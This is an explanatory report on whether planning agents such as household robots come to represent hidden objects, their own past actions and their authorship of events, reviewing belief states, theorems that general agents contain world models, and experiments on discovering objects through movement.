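# Whether planning agents in the physical world acquire stable object concepts and a sense of their own past actions

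## The question and the three capacities it concerns

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and chooses actions. Unlike a chess program, which has access to the whole board at every move, a household robot has to act on things it can't currently observe because they are behind doors, under lids or in other rooms. The robot put some of them there itself. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and cognitive science study what such an agent has to represent internally to do this well. The question here is whether planning under these conditions leads an agent to represent objects as continuing to exist while out of sight, to remember what it has done, and to model itself as the one who did it.

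Suppose a household robot puts a key in the left of two identical drawers, closes the drawer and leaves the room. An hour later, someone asks it for the key. The robot can't tell from its current camera image which drawer holds the key. If it reliably opens the left one anyway, something from an hour ago affected its choice. There are several things this could be, and people often confuse them.

### Three capacities

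To look for the key, the robot must treat it as still existing somewhere while no camera shows it. This is object permanence, a term from Jean Piaget's work on infants. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) gives a behavioural definition that also applies to machines: an agent has object permanence if it behaves as though objects continue to exist when it cannot directly perceive them.

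Own-action memory is information an agent stores about its own earlier actions that can affect what it does now. In the kitchen example, this would be a trace of an act such as letting go of the key or pushing the drawer shut.

Authorship is the fact that this robot, rather than a housemate or another machine, caused the event. An agent represents authorship if something inside it marks the event as its own doing. Representing authorship is one part of what people mean by a self-model, which is a representation of the agent's own body, abilities or states that it can use in prediction. An agent can have some parts of a self-model without others. For example, a robot can have an accurate model of its own arm but no record of what the arm did this morning.

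A robot can have object permanence without remembering its own actions. If it watches a housemate put a key away, it can find the key later, though it has no act of its own to remember. Less obviously, the same can be true when the robot put the key away itself, if it only changed the key's recorded location from "table" to "left drawer". An hour later it fetches the key without error, but nothing in its memory shows how the key got there. A record of actions can still help. *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning* compares models that locate a hidden target in 1,371 synthesized videos, with and without annotations of the actions, and both neural and rule-based models did significantly better with them. The experimenters supplied those annotations, so the result shows that the information is useful but not whether an agent would come to store it unprompted.

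An agent can also have own-action memory without authorship. Suppose the robot keeps a log with the line "key placed in left drawer, 9:14". The line records the robot's own act and guides what it does now, so it counts as own-action memory. But if a second robot of the same make writes to the same log in the same format, the first robot can't tell from the line which of them placed the key. It can still fetch the key, but the missing information matters when something depends on who acted. For example, if its gripper has recently been dropping things, it has reason to check the floor only if it placed the key itself.

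### Acting on what is out of sight

Partial observability means that the current observation does not determine the state of the world. Two closed, identical drawers are about the smallest example. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for this problem from operations research into AI. It starts with a robot in a large office building, where its movements sometimes fail and a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot maps its latest observation directly to an action, it will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. In the kitchen it will open the same drawer every time, wherever the key is. Choosing at random is a little better because it keeps the robot from getting stuck in a loop. To act well, the robot needs memory of earlier actions and observations, and with only two drawers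 one can calculate how much worse it does without that memory.

Their remedy is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, given all past observations and actions. For the key, it might assign 95 percent to the left drawer, 4 percent to the right drawer and 1 percent to the floor. The agent computes each new belief from the old one, its last action and what it now observes.

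In a small example from the paper, an agent is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, which the agent would recognise, and the other three look alike. The agent first assigns equal probability to each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 10 percent for the first square and 45 percent each for the second and the fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to almost 74 percent. The agent's belief changes even though its view stays the same, because it combines the move it just tried with the fact that it did not see the goal.

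In theory, an agent can plan well without remembering its actions. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once an agent has a properly computed belief state, no further data about its past actions or observations would tell it more about the current state of the world or raise its expected reward. The agent can therefore discard its record of each action after using it to update the belief state. A robot that keeps nothing from the morning except a 95 percent probability that an object is in the left drawer can be acting as well as possible, with object permanence but no memory of its own actions.

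This holds for exact beliefs, but real robots have approximate ones, so going back to the record may well help. The claim also depends on what counts as the state of the world. If the robot is rewarded for correctly telling a housemate who moved the key, then who moved it is part of the state, and the robot's belief has to include it.

### Planning and world models

Planning means choosing actions by evaluating where a sequence of them would lead. The robot plans if, before it moves, it compares going to the kitchen and opening the left drawer with going there and opening the right one. Some programs do this by explicit search; MuZero, a game-playing program, runs a tree search over a learned model of its environment. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) define planning without requiring an explicit model. By their definition,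 an agent plans if, by whatever method, it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the result to influence what it does. This report uses that wider definition because a process that a network learned could need to keep track of hidden objects and past actions just as much as a search that a programmer wrote.

Bush and colleagues study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The whole board is visible at every step, so an agent can plan without keeping track of anything hidden. Evidence that an agent plans is therefore not enough to show that it has object permanence, let alone a sense of self.

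"World model" has no universally accepted definition, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six kinds of system that go by the name, including models that predict the results of actions, video generators, and engines for producing synthetic training data. They distinguish a narrow sense, in which a world model predicts what would happen if the agent took given actions, from a broad sense, in which it is any model that predicts or generates future states. They think much of the confusion comes from treating evidence gathered under the broad sense as if it settled the narrow question.

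Other uses of "world model" fit neither reading. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only an internal representation of the current state and leave aside the effects of actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), means "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of entities. That definition may suit other purposes, but using it here would settle the question about lasting objects by definition.

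A world model here means internal information sufficient to predict what will follow from a given state and action, which is close to the narrow reading of the term. It need not be a separate module or produce pictures, and its information need not be sorted into objects. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, similarly treats belief state, object structure and memory as distinct functions that an agent's internal state can serve, which overlap but are not interchangeable.

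### Built in, trained for, or emergent

A designer who wants the robot to find keys can give it a table that lists every object and its last known place. The robot then has object permanence because the designer built it in. *Enforcing Object Permanence Using Hierarchical Object-Centric Generative Models* (Van de Maele et al., 2022) takes a similar but more sophisticated approach, using a predictive model that ties its representations of objects to an inferred location. The designer can instead train for the capacity directly, by showing a network thousands of scenes with a hidden key and correcting it whenever it outputs the wrong drawer.

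A capacity is emergent if it arises in training even though nobody built it into the architecture or named it in the training objective. If the robot is rewarded only for handing people what they ask for, and it learns to keep track of things in closed drawers as a result, its object permanence is emergent. Only this case bears on whether planning leads agents to such capacities. The table and the corrected network just show that a machine can have object permanence.

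Li and colleagues define emergence more strictly. They do not count a representation as emergent if a simple function can compute it from the network's output, because the task more or less forced the network to form it. They also distinguish this sense from another common one, in which an emergent ability is one that appears suddenly during training.

The boundary of what counts as emergent is not always sharp. *Object Permanence Emerges in a Random Walk along Memory* (2022) describes a method that trains a memory to stay coherent over time, without labels for where hidden objects are. The researchers nevertheless chose this objective to get a network that localizes hidden objects. The result technically meets the definition, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would pick up while learning to do chores. Memory raises a similar difficulty, since almost any agent that could solve the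 drawers problem has some store that a designer provided. The contents of that store can still be emergent if the designer did not decide what goes into it.

### Three kinds of test and how they mislead

The obvious test is to hide the key and see which drawer the robot opens. False positives typically come from shortcuts that produce the right behaviour. If the key was always in the left drawer during training, the robot can pass by habitually opening that drawer. It can also pass by habitually leaving the right drawer slightly open whenever the key is in it, then looking for the gap.

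Burden and colleagues describe a test in which a reward rolls to the left behind a screen. An agent without object permanence may pass because going forward and turning left has earned it rewards before, while an agent with object permanence may navigate so badly that it runs out of time. They developed a statistical method to infer abilities from patterns of success and failure over many varied tasks. To check it, one team invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results, and another team tried to infer the abilities from those results alone. The method led to a correct description in about 75 percent of cases, but it could not identify the "fraudsters", agents that followed rules such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. That rule is hard to detect because it usually works, but it fails when the object moves unseen. If a key is in one of two drawers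 and someone swaps the drawers, the rule leads to the wrong drawer, whereas a robot that keeps track of the key should go to the one that holds it.

Careful behavioural studies therefore include simple alternatives for comparison. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares trained agents with children, random agents and hand-coded rule-followers, and adds control tasks. Even a perfect score doesn't settle whether an agent has a model of its world. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, but it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game.

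Researchers therefore look inside the network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the network's internal activity. If a probe can tell which drawer holds the key while the robot is still in the hallway, the activity contains that information, though the robot may not use it. Li and colleagues give the extreme case of a network whose activity has two parts, one containing a model of the world and the other determining everything the network does. They also warn that the information may already have been in the input. If the robot receives its log with every camera image, a probe may find the drawer only because the network passed the log along. Bush and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw observation of the Sokoban board, and the probes on the agent's internal activity did far better.

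An intervention changes a network's internal activity, or the agent's situation, to test what causes its behaviour. Li and colleagues recount one on a network that had learned to predict the text of product reviews. Researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favourable, and by fixing its value they could make the network produce positive or negative text. Bush and colleagues similarly steered their agent by altering the plans they had found inside it.

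An intervention is less convincing evidence of a capacity when it damages other abilities too. Deleting a large enough part of the robot's activity will stop it from fetching the key, but may also stop it from finding the kitchen. Overwriting "left" with "right" is much more convincing if the robot then crosses the house as competently as before and opens the right-hand drawer.

The most direct way to test for authorship is to change the situation. In one run the robot puts the key in the left drawer, and in another a housemate does so while the robot watches. The kitchen ends up the same. If neither the robot's later behaviour nor its internal activity differs between the runs, it does not represent who acted, however reliably it fetches the key. A difference is harder to interpret, because the camera recorded a gripper in one run and a hand in the other. An agent that stores only the picture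 would also show a difference.

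## What theorems prove about the internal models of competent agents

Behavioural tests, probes and interventions give evidence about the particular agents examined, whereas a theorem can cover every agent that does well enough at some range of tasks, whatever its architecture or training. A theorem would settle the question if it proved that any agent competent at long tasks must have an internal model that includes lasting objects and a record of the agent's own actions. Existing theorems prove only part of this.

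The theorems measure competence by regret, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible, here as a fraction of the best. If the best possible agent would find the key 90 percent of the time and a robot finds it 45 percent of the time, the robot's regret is 0.5.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published an influential theorem, and their paper's title states its conclusion: *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat that controls a room's temperature. The title suggests that nothing can control the temperature well without containing a model of the room.

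Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. Such a policy always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as the model. But a policy that responds to every state with the same action is also deterministic. If a room happens to stay at a steady temperature with the heater on low, a heater stuck on low regulates it perfectly. The heater would then count as a model of the room, even though nothing in it varies with the state of the room.

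To rule this out, a theorem needs tasks that a constant policy fails and a stricter definition of a model.

### Environment, goals and failure rate

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite set of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a probability P that does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the full current state. These assumptions exclude much of an ordinary kitchen, where closed drawers have unknown contents and a glass stays broken once the robot has dropped it.

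They define a world model as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, with a limit on the error. Anyone with accurate estimates could simulate the environment. A heater stuck on low doesn't meet this definition.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n such sub-goals, where n is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot succeeds if it either repairs a machine through a fixed series of steps or finds an engineer and reports the fault.

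The agent is a policy that takes in a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Its failure rate δ limits its regret, so on every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With δ = 0.1, if the best policy would achieve some goal 80 percent of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. These conditions don't restrict how the agent works or require it to plan.

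### Reading a model off the agent's choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals and looking only at its first action. Suppose a sticky drawer opens on 70 percent of pulls, and an outsider wants to learn this number from the robot. The outsider gives the robot an either-or goal. The robot can press a blue button or a red button, and then it pulls the drawer ten times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the drawer opens at most k times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the drawer opens more than k times.

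Once the robot has pressed a button, it can keep going back and pulling the drawer, but it can't influence how often the drawer opens. Its only real decision is which button to press, and to choose well it must correctly judge which outcome is more likely.

With k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 percent and the chance of more than six is 65 percent, so the best choice is red. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so the best choice is blue. An outsider who raises k one step at a time will see an optimal robot switch from red to blue at k = 7. Seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7 for the chance of an opening, which in this case is exactly right. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the outsider a model of the whole environment.

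An imperfect robot can switch only slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at six, seven or eight. It could not still choose red at k = 8, because the chance of more than eight openings is 15 percent and the chance of at most eight is 85 percent, so red would give it less than half of the best possible success rate. With more pulls, the range of possible switching points becomes a smaller fraction of the total, so deeper goals give better estimates. A goal with N pulls has depth 2N + 1 because it has one sub-goal for the button, then two for each pull. In the first, the robot has to reach the drawer and pull it, and in the second, a particular result has to follow.

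Writing P̂ for the estimate, the theorem is that for any depth n greater than 1

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with probability 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error at depth 51 (25 attempts) is at most the square root of 0.5/45, or about 0.105. At depth 501 (250 attempts), it is at most about 0.033. For any failure rate below 1, the error can be made arbitrarily small if the agent can handle deep enough goals.

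The error bound is weak for rare events. If the key slips behind the drawer 1 percent of the time, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, or about twice that probability, so an agent could treat the slip as impossible and still meet the conditions.

Richens and colleagues state the theorem for agents that are competent at every goal up to depth n, but their proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, and they think other sets of simple tasks would also work. Whether ordinary chores make up such a set is an open question. A robot could be excellent at fetching keys but very bad at deciding whether a drawer is likely to open more than twelve times in 25 pulls, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

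### Agents that only look one step ahead

The bound gives no information at depth 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result about myopic agents, whose goals all concern what happens immediately after their first action. No procedure can derive any limit on a transition probability from such an agent, even one that is optimal at all such goals.

An agent that only has to open a drawer on its next move needs to know that pulling works at least as well as pushing, but not whether pulling works 70 percent of the time or 2 percent. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is optimal there, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability of success.

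This supports part of the idea that planning leads to internal models, since the requirement appears only when goals take several steps. However, the theorem is about how well an agent achieves such goals, so it would apply equally to an agent that did well without evaluating future actions.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training, and queried them with goals up to a maximum depth that ranged from 10 to 600.

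The average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and queried to depth 10, and 0.031 for agents trained on 10,000 steps and queried to depth 200 or more. Most of this reduction came from training. At depth 50, increasing training from 500 to 10,000 steps cut the error from 0.157 to 0.034. For the agents with the least training, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 cut it only from 0.171 to 0.155.

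All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still worked when average regret was fairly low. This is encouraging because any real agent will fail at some goals.

But each of these agents had an explicit model of the environment and used it to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour alone when one is known to be there, but not that an agent built without a model will form one. Richens and colleagues base that claim on the theorem, which they use to argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no internal models. The Sokoban-playing agent of Bush and colleagues, which learned to plan without being given an explicit model, is closer to the empirical evidence needed for the claim.

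### Agents that randomise and cannot see everything

The theorem assumes a deterministic agent in a fully visible world. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

If an agent chooses between the buttons at random, with probabilities that depend on the goal, an outsider can look for the value of k at which blue becomes the more likely choice. This works only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that is allowed to lose half of the best success rate can toss a coin on every query, and its choices then reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. For an outcome with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 attempts, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105. Cifuentes thinks this is reasonable, since a randomising agent can partly avoid learning which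 choice is better.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Each goal lets the agent choose between only two fixed sequences, such as the drawer opening three times in a row or sticking five times in a row. This makes it a little more plausible that a realistic agent would meet the conditions.

The extension to partial observability holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes himself finds this counterintuitive, and his explanation leaves the theorem with little relevance to objects hidden from a robot in closed drawers, though it first appears to apply to them.

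In his setting the agent receives only observations, but the goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. In the proof, the optimal policy chooses one of the two opening actions and then moves at random for ever. Because the agent can get from any state to any other and there is no time limit, a random walk will eventually make all the required attempts. The agent therefore never has to work out where it is. It only has to get its first choice right, and for this it needs the transition probability.

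In the kitchen, the agent must therefore have information about how often the drawer sticks, which is a fixed fact about the world. It can be optimal at these goals without tracking where the key is now, and all it needs to retain about its own past is that it has already made its first move.

Cifuentes notes that the result would fail for goals about observations. If all states look alike, an agent can be optimal at such goals while knowing nothing about the transition probabilities. He adds that penalising the agent for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since random wandering would no longer be optimal. Both caveats apply to a robot fetching a key, because it will mostly be judged by what people can see and is under time pressure.

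### How the agent's own action enters its belief

Keeping track of a hidden key requires information about the present state of this particular kitchen. The standard way to carry that information is Kaelbling and colleagues' belief state. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, it computes its new belief b′ from its old belief b by

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s')\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b, a)}$$

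Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and Z(o | s′) is the probability of observing o in state s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent's own action enters mainly through T but also affects the denominator.

Suppose the robot is holding the key, and its arm blocks the camera while it puts the key in one of two drawers. Whichever drawer it aims for, it succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise puts the key in the other one by mistake. It then closes both drawers and sees two identical fronts. That view is equally likely whichever drawer holds the key, so Z has no effect on the result. The robot's belief that the key is on the left is 0.9 if it aimed left and 0.1 if it aimed right, and this difference comes entirely from the action.

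In the formula, the robot's own act is a known input, a, while the robot has to infer a housemate's act from what it observes. This difference doesn't give the robot a lasting sense of authorship, because the calculated belief doesn't preserve it. A belief of 0.9 that the object is in the left drawer is the same whether it came from the robot's own action or from watching someone else.

An agent that computes such beliefs can act optimally, but it does not follow that an agent must compute them, or anything like them, to act well.

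### Betting tests

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, tries to prove that an agent needs something like a belief state to perform well. The tasks are bets about what the agent will observe. At some point in its history, the agent receives a sequence of actions and a possible result, for example "open the left drawer" and "the key is visible". It bets for or against the result. The actions are then carried out, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. The bet doesn't affect the world.

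If the result has probability p, the best bet succeeds with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Nayebi calls the distance between p and one half the margin, m. An agent that makes the worse bet a fraction w of the time has regret

$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

The second factor grows with m, so a wrong bet adds more regret when the outcome is less like a coin toss. If the margin is at least γ, always betting wrong gives a regret of at least c(γ) = 4γ/(1+2γ). An agent with low average regret therefore seldom makes the worse bet on tests with a clear answer, so it must have enough information to tell likely results from unlikely ones.

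An agent should make the same bet whether the chance of a result is 60 or 90 percent, so even good bets do not reveal exact probabilities. To recover them, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of success, and varies that chance. With ten lotteries and an agent that has no regret, the recovered probabilities have a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

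Nayebi also claims that low regret under partial observability does not in general let anyone recover the transition probabilities. This is compatible with Cifuentes's result, despite the apparent contradiction, because the tasks differ: Cifuentes's goals refer to true states that the agent may never be able to identify, while Nayebi's bets refer only to observations. Nayebi's tasks are closer to those of a robot, whose owner might ask whether the key will be there when the drawer opens.

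Another advantage of Nayebi's approach is that it limits average regret, so an agent may fail completely at some tasks. However, this makes the guarantee less accurate. In a fully visible world, Nayebi's bound on the error in the transition probabilities includes the average regret divided by c(γ). That term does not shrink as goals get deeper, and because c(γ) is below 1, it is always larger than the average regret. Richens and colleagues' bound does shrink towards zero, but only for agents that never fail badly.

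### What forgetting costs

Nayebi's theorem about memory concerns two histories that end in the same observation. The agent's memory can be any summary of its history, as long as the history affects the agent's bets only through that summary. If both histories have the same summary, the memory has merged them.

Suppose that on some test the better bet is "yes" after one history and "no" after the other, each with a margin of at least γ. The agent must bet "yes" with the same probability after both histories, so averaged over the two it makes the worse bet exactly half of the time. Its average regret on that test is therefore at least c(γ)/2.

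In practice, not every test will be like this. Let q be the probability that, for a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn test, the memory merges the pair and the test calls for opposite bets. By the theorem, average regret is at least q·c(γ)/2.

In the two-drawer example, a simple case, the robot aimed for the left drawer in one history and the right drawer in the other, and it now sees two closed drawer fronts in both. The test is to open the left drawer and see whether the key is there. The key is there with probability 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second, so γ = 0.4 and c(γ) = 1.6/1.8, or about 0.889. If this is the only pair and the only test, and the memory merges the two histories, then q = 1 and regret is at least 0.444.

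A direct calculation gives the same result. A robot that remembers which drawer it aimed for can bet correctly 90 percent of the time. If a forgetful robot bets "yes" with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8x after the first history and 0.9 − 0.8x after the second. The average is 0.5 for any x, so its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.444. In this example, the bet is equivalent to choosing which drawer to open, so a forgetful robot that may open only one drawer will find the key half of the time instead of nine times in ten.

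The minimum regret from forgetting falls quickly in less extreme cases. If putting the key away is so unreliable that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a robot that forgets has a regret of at least 0.167. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 but only one test in ten concerns the key, the minimum average regret is 0.044. A robot with an overall regret of 0.05 could then be unable to remember where it put anything. And if the robot has time to open both drawers, it will find the key without any memory, though this takes a few extra seconds. A robot has the most reason to remember when mistakes are serious and searching is slow.

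The theorem also assumes that the two histories end in the same observation. If a robot leaves a drawer slightly open to mark where the key is, the histories end in different observations, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot needs memory.

### Recoverable is not the same as represented

Suppose a robot contained only a table of the best first action for every possible goal. An outsider could use the procedure with the buttons to calculate the transition probabilities from many entries in the table. But no single entry would be a transition probability, and the robot would never use one.

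Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem concerns a model encoded in the policy and doesn't establish whether or how the agent uses it, for instance in planning. They also say that they recover the environment's actual dynamics, up to some error, and not the agent's own model. However, they make the stronger claim that any sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model in its internal activity, since that activity determines the policy.

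This is true only of the agent's activity across many goals. When the robot faces a single either-or goal with k = 3, it only has to decide that more than three openings is the better bet. Nothing in its activity at that moment needs to specify 0.7. The number follows from how the robot's choice changes as k changes, so a probe applied while it pursues one goal might not find the number, even though the theorem holds.

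A real network can't store a table of this size, so one that does well on goals absent from its training presumably contains something more compact. This inference is reasonable, and I think most people who find the theorem impressive rely on it. But it depends on facts about how networks learn and generalise that are not among the theorem's assumptions.

Researchers usually test whether an agent uses a model by intervening and observing how it behaves. Richens and colleagues object that this risks circular reasoning, because expecting sensible behaviour after an intervention already assumes that the agent has a causal model. The objection would be serious if researchers took sensible behaviour for granted, but a well-run experiment tests whether it occurs.

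### What the theorems leave open about memory, authorship and objects

Richens and colleagues' theorem provides no evidence that agents acquire memory. The agent's policy receives the whole history, including all past actions, as an input at every step, so the agent can use its past without storing anything. It also doesn't need the history for the goals in the proof, because after its first action the best policy is to keep returning to the drawer and pulling it, without counting how often it has opened.

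Nayebi's theorem requires the agent's memory to preserve certain differences between histories. In the drawers case, the robot has to retain something that differs between aiming left and aiming right, but it doesn't have to remember the act itself. It could store "the key is probably on the left" or "open the left drawer when asked" instead. Of the three capacities, the theorem requires behaviour that looks like object permanence on the tested questions and leaves own-action memory optional.

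The theorems are even further from showing that an agent must remember which past actions were its own. If the robot put the key in the left drawer in one history and a housemate did in another, and the key is there with probability 0.9 in both, then every bet about the key's location will be the same. A memory can merge the two histories without making those bets any worse. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and keep no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match up to a relabelling. An agent that keeps no unnecessary distinctions and only ever faces questions about the key's location will therefore forget who put it there.

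Different tasks would change this. For the robot whose gripper has been dropping things, suppose the key is on the floor with probability 0.8 if the robot handled it and 0.2 if the housemate did. On the test "look at the floor and see whether the key is there", merging the two histories causes a loss of at least 0.375, so a competent agent has to distinguish them. As Nayebi puts it, necessity depends on the task. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Even an agent that distinguishes the two histories may only be telling a gripper from a hand, rather than recognizing its own past actions.

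Whether an agent caused an event often depends on what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi shows that even a perfect set of transition probabilities does not in general contain that information. The proof uses two tiny worlds, which can be pictured as a lamp with a button. In the first world, the lamp comes on at random half of the time, and the button does nothing. In the second, the lamp is also set to come on at random half of the time, but pressing the button reverses the outcome. The transition probabilities are identical, because in both worlds the lamp is on half of the time whether or not the robot presses the button. If the robot presses the button and the lamp is on, then in the first world it would have been on anyway, while in the second the press turned it on. An agent could therefore predict the lamp as well as anyone can and still have no basis for saying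 whether it turned the lamp on.

Richens and colleagues list attribution among the abilities that a world model can support, but only with additional assumptions about the structure of the world. Such assumptions are often easy to make in the kitchen. When a robot lets go of a key above a drawer, there is rarely another plausible explanation of how the key got into the drawer. It may therefore be easy for a physical agent to learn who did what, but no theorem here shows that it must learn this.

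None of these results divides a state into parts, such as objects. State 17 might be "key in the left drawer, lamp on" and state 4 might be "key in the left drawer, lamp off", with nothing to indicate that they have a key in common. In Richens and colleagues' experiment, the 20 states were labels with random connections between them, so there were no objects for an agent to find. Nayebi's tests refer to sequences of observations, which need not contain objects either.

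An agent that must pass a wider range of tests may have to behave more like one with object concepts. If someone sometimes swaps the drawers while the robot watches, a stored instruction to open the left one will fail, so the robot has to update its memory with each swap. But a single bit that flips at every swap would be enough, and it is debatable whether that bit represents a key.

Ten objects that could each be in any of ten places have ten billion possible arrangements. An agent could in principle treat each arrangement as a separate state, or it could store one location for each object, which takes only ten entries. The second method is more practical, but the theorems don't account for how much memory or training data an agent needs, so they allow either method.

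## Arguments for and against objects and a self in a planner's model

A planner has to predict where things will be after each action it considers, which takes far more information than a list of where they are now. The best general reason to expect a planner to represent objects separately is that doing so reduces how much of this information it has to learn and store.

### The economy argument

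Suppose, as before, that ten things can each be in any of ten places, which gives 10^10 arrangements. For each action, a flat transition table lists the probability of going from each arrangement to each possible next one, so it has 10^20 entries per action. If the things move independently, the robot can instead keep one table per thing, with ten current places and ten next places. Each table has 100 entries per action, for a total of 1,000.

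The saving in experience probably matters more than the saving in memory. When a robot with a flat table pushes a tray and learns what happens to the key, it learns this for only one arrangement of the other nine things. If someone then moves a spoon, the robot is in a different state, for which it has no data. With separate tables, what it learned about the key still applies.

Here, independence means that a thing's next place depends only on the action and its own current place. This often fails in a kitchen, where a key in a bowl moves when the bowl does. If each thing's next place also depends on the place of one other thing, the total rises from 1,000 entries to 10,000, and with two others it rises to 100,000. Even if it depends on the places of all ten, the total is 10^12, which is still a hundred million times smaller than the flat table. But this figure assumes that chance affects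 each thing separately, which is false when two cups are sliding toward a gap with room for only one. The economy argument is therefore strong when interactions are few and local, but weak when many things interact at once, as in a drawer full of tangled cables.

Hidden things complicate this further. If the robot's beliefs about ten things are independent, it needs only 100 probabilities. But suppose it hears something metal fall behind the fridge and knows it must have been either the key or the bottle opener. If it later finds the key in a drawer, it should conclude that the bottle opener is behind the fridge. Two separate lists of probabilities can't represent that connection, so the robot has to store some beliefs about pairs of things.

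The argument is also a reason to divide the state into parts, but it doesn't show that the parts should be objects. A robot could instead keep a record of what is in each place. This works well while everything stays put. But when someone carries the key from the table to a drawer, the drawer's new contents depend on what was on the table, so the robot has to relate the records of different places whenever something moves. If it keeps a record for the key, it only has to change the key's location. Objects are the simpler division because many physical things move as wholes and keep their properties as they move, and an agent might be able to discover this for itself.

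### Finding objects by moving

Laflaquière and Hemion (2015), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, define an object by what an agent can predict about it. An agent that sees the cap of a bottle can predict that it will see the label if it moves its gaze down, whether the bottle is on a table or in a fridge. An object is thus a part of experience whose structure stays fixed while its surroundings change. Formally, it is a set of sensory states s, together with the motor changes Δm that lead from one to another, such that

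$$P(s_i, \Delta m_{ij}, s_j) \ge \alpha$$

for every pair of states in the set. P is the probability of getting from the first state to the second by that movement, and α is a threshold near the highest certainty the agent can achieve.

In the first simulation, the world is a row of 150 cells, each with a random value from 1 to 10. The object is a block of 40 adjacent cells whose values never change. The agent sees three cells at a time and can move its sensor along the row, but it starts with no information about what its signals mean. It explores the first scene and stores every transition it finds between distinctive views. The simulation then repeatedly moves the object to a random position, and each time the agent checks which stored transitions still hold.

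After 350 changes, the object appeared as seven sensory states whose transitions had held in every scene. The background also formed a group because it had never changed. When Laflaquière and Hemion gave the background a 5 percent chance of changing between scenes, its transitions became improbable and only the object's stayed reliable. A second simulation, with three objects in a two-dimensional world, produced three such groups.

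Le Hir, Sigaud and Laflaquière (2018), in *Identification of Invariant Sensorimotor Structures*, made the task harder by drawing the pixels of the objects and the background from the same random distribution, so no still picture could reveal the objects. Two objects, each five to seven pixels across, moved around a 20-by-20-pixel grid, and the agent moved a 3-by-3-pixel sensor at random for 30 million steps. The algorithm grouped similar views into 250 states, counted how often each movement led from one state to another, and searched for groups of reliably linked states. It found three groups, one for each object and a loosely connected one for the background. The agent could predict the rest of an object from a single patch of it.

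When Le Hir and colleagues removed the motor commands from the data, the algorithm could no longer find the objects. This is because moving two pixels to the right from a given patch of an object nearly always leads to the same next patch, but if the size and direction of the move are unknown, almost any patch can come next. In this setting, an agent needs to register its own movements to discover objects.

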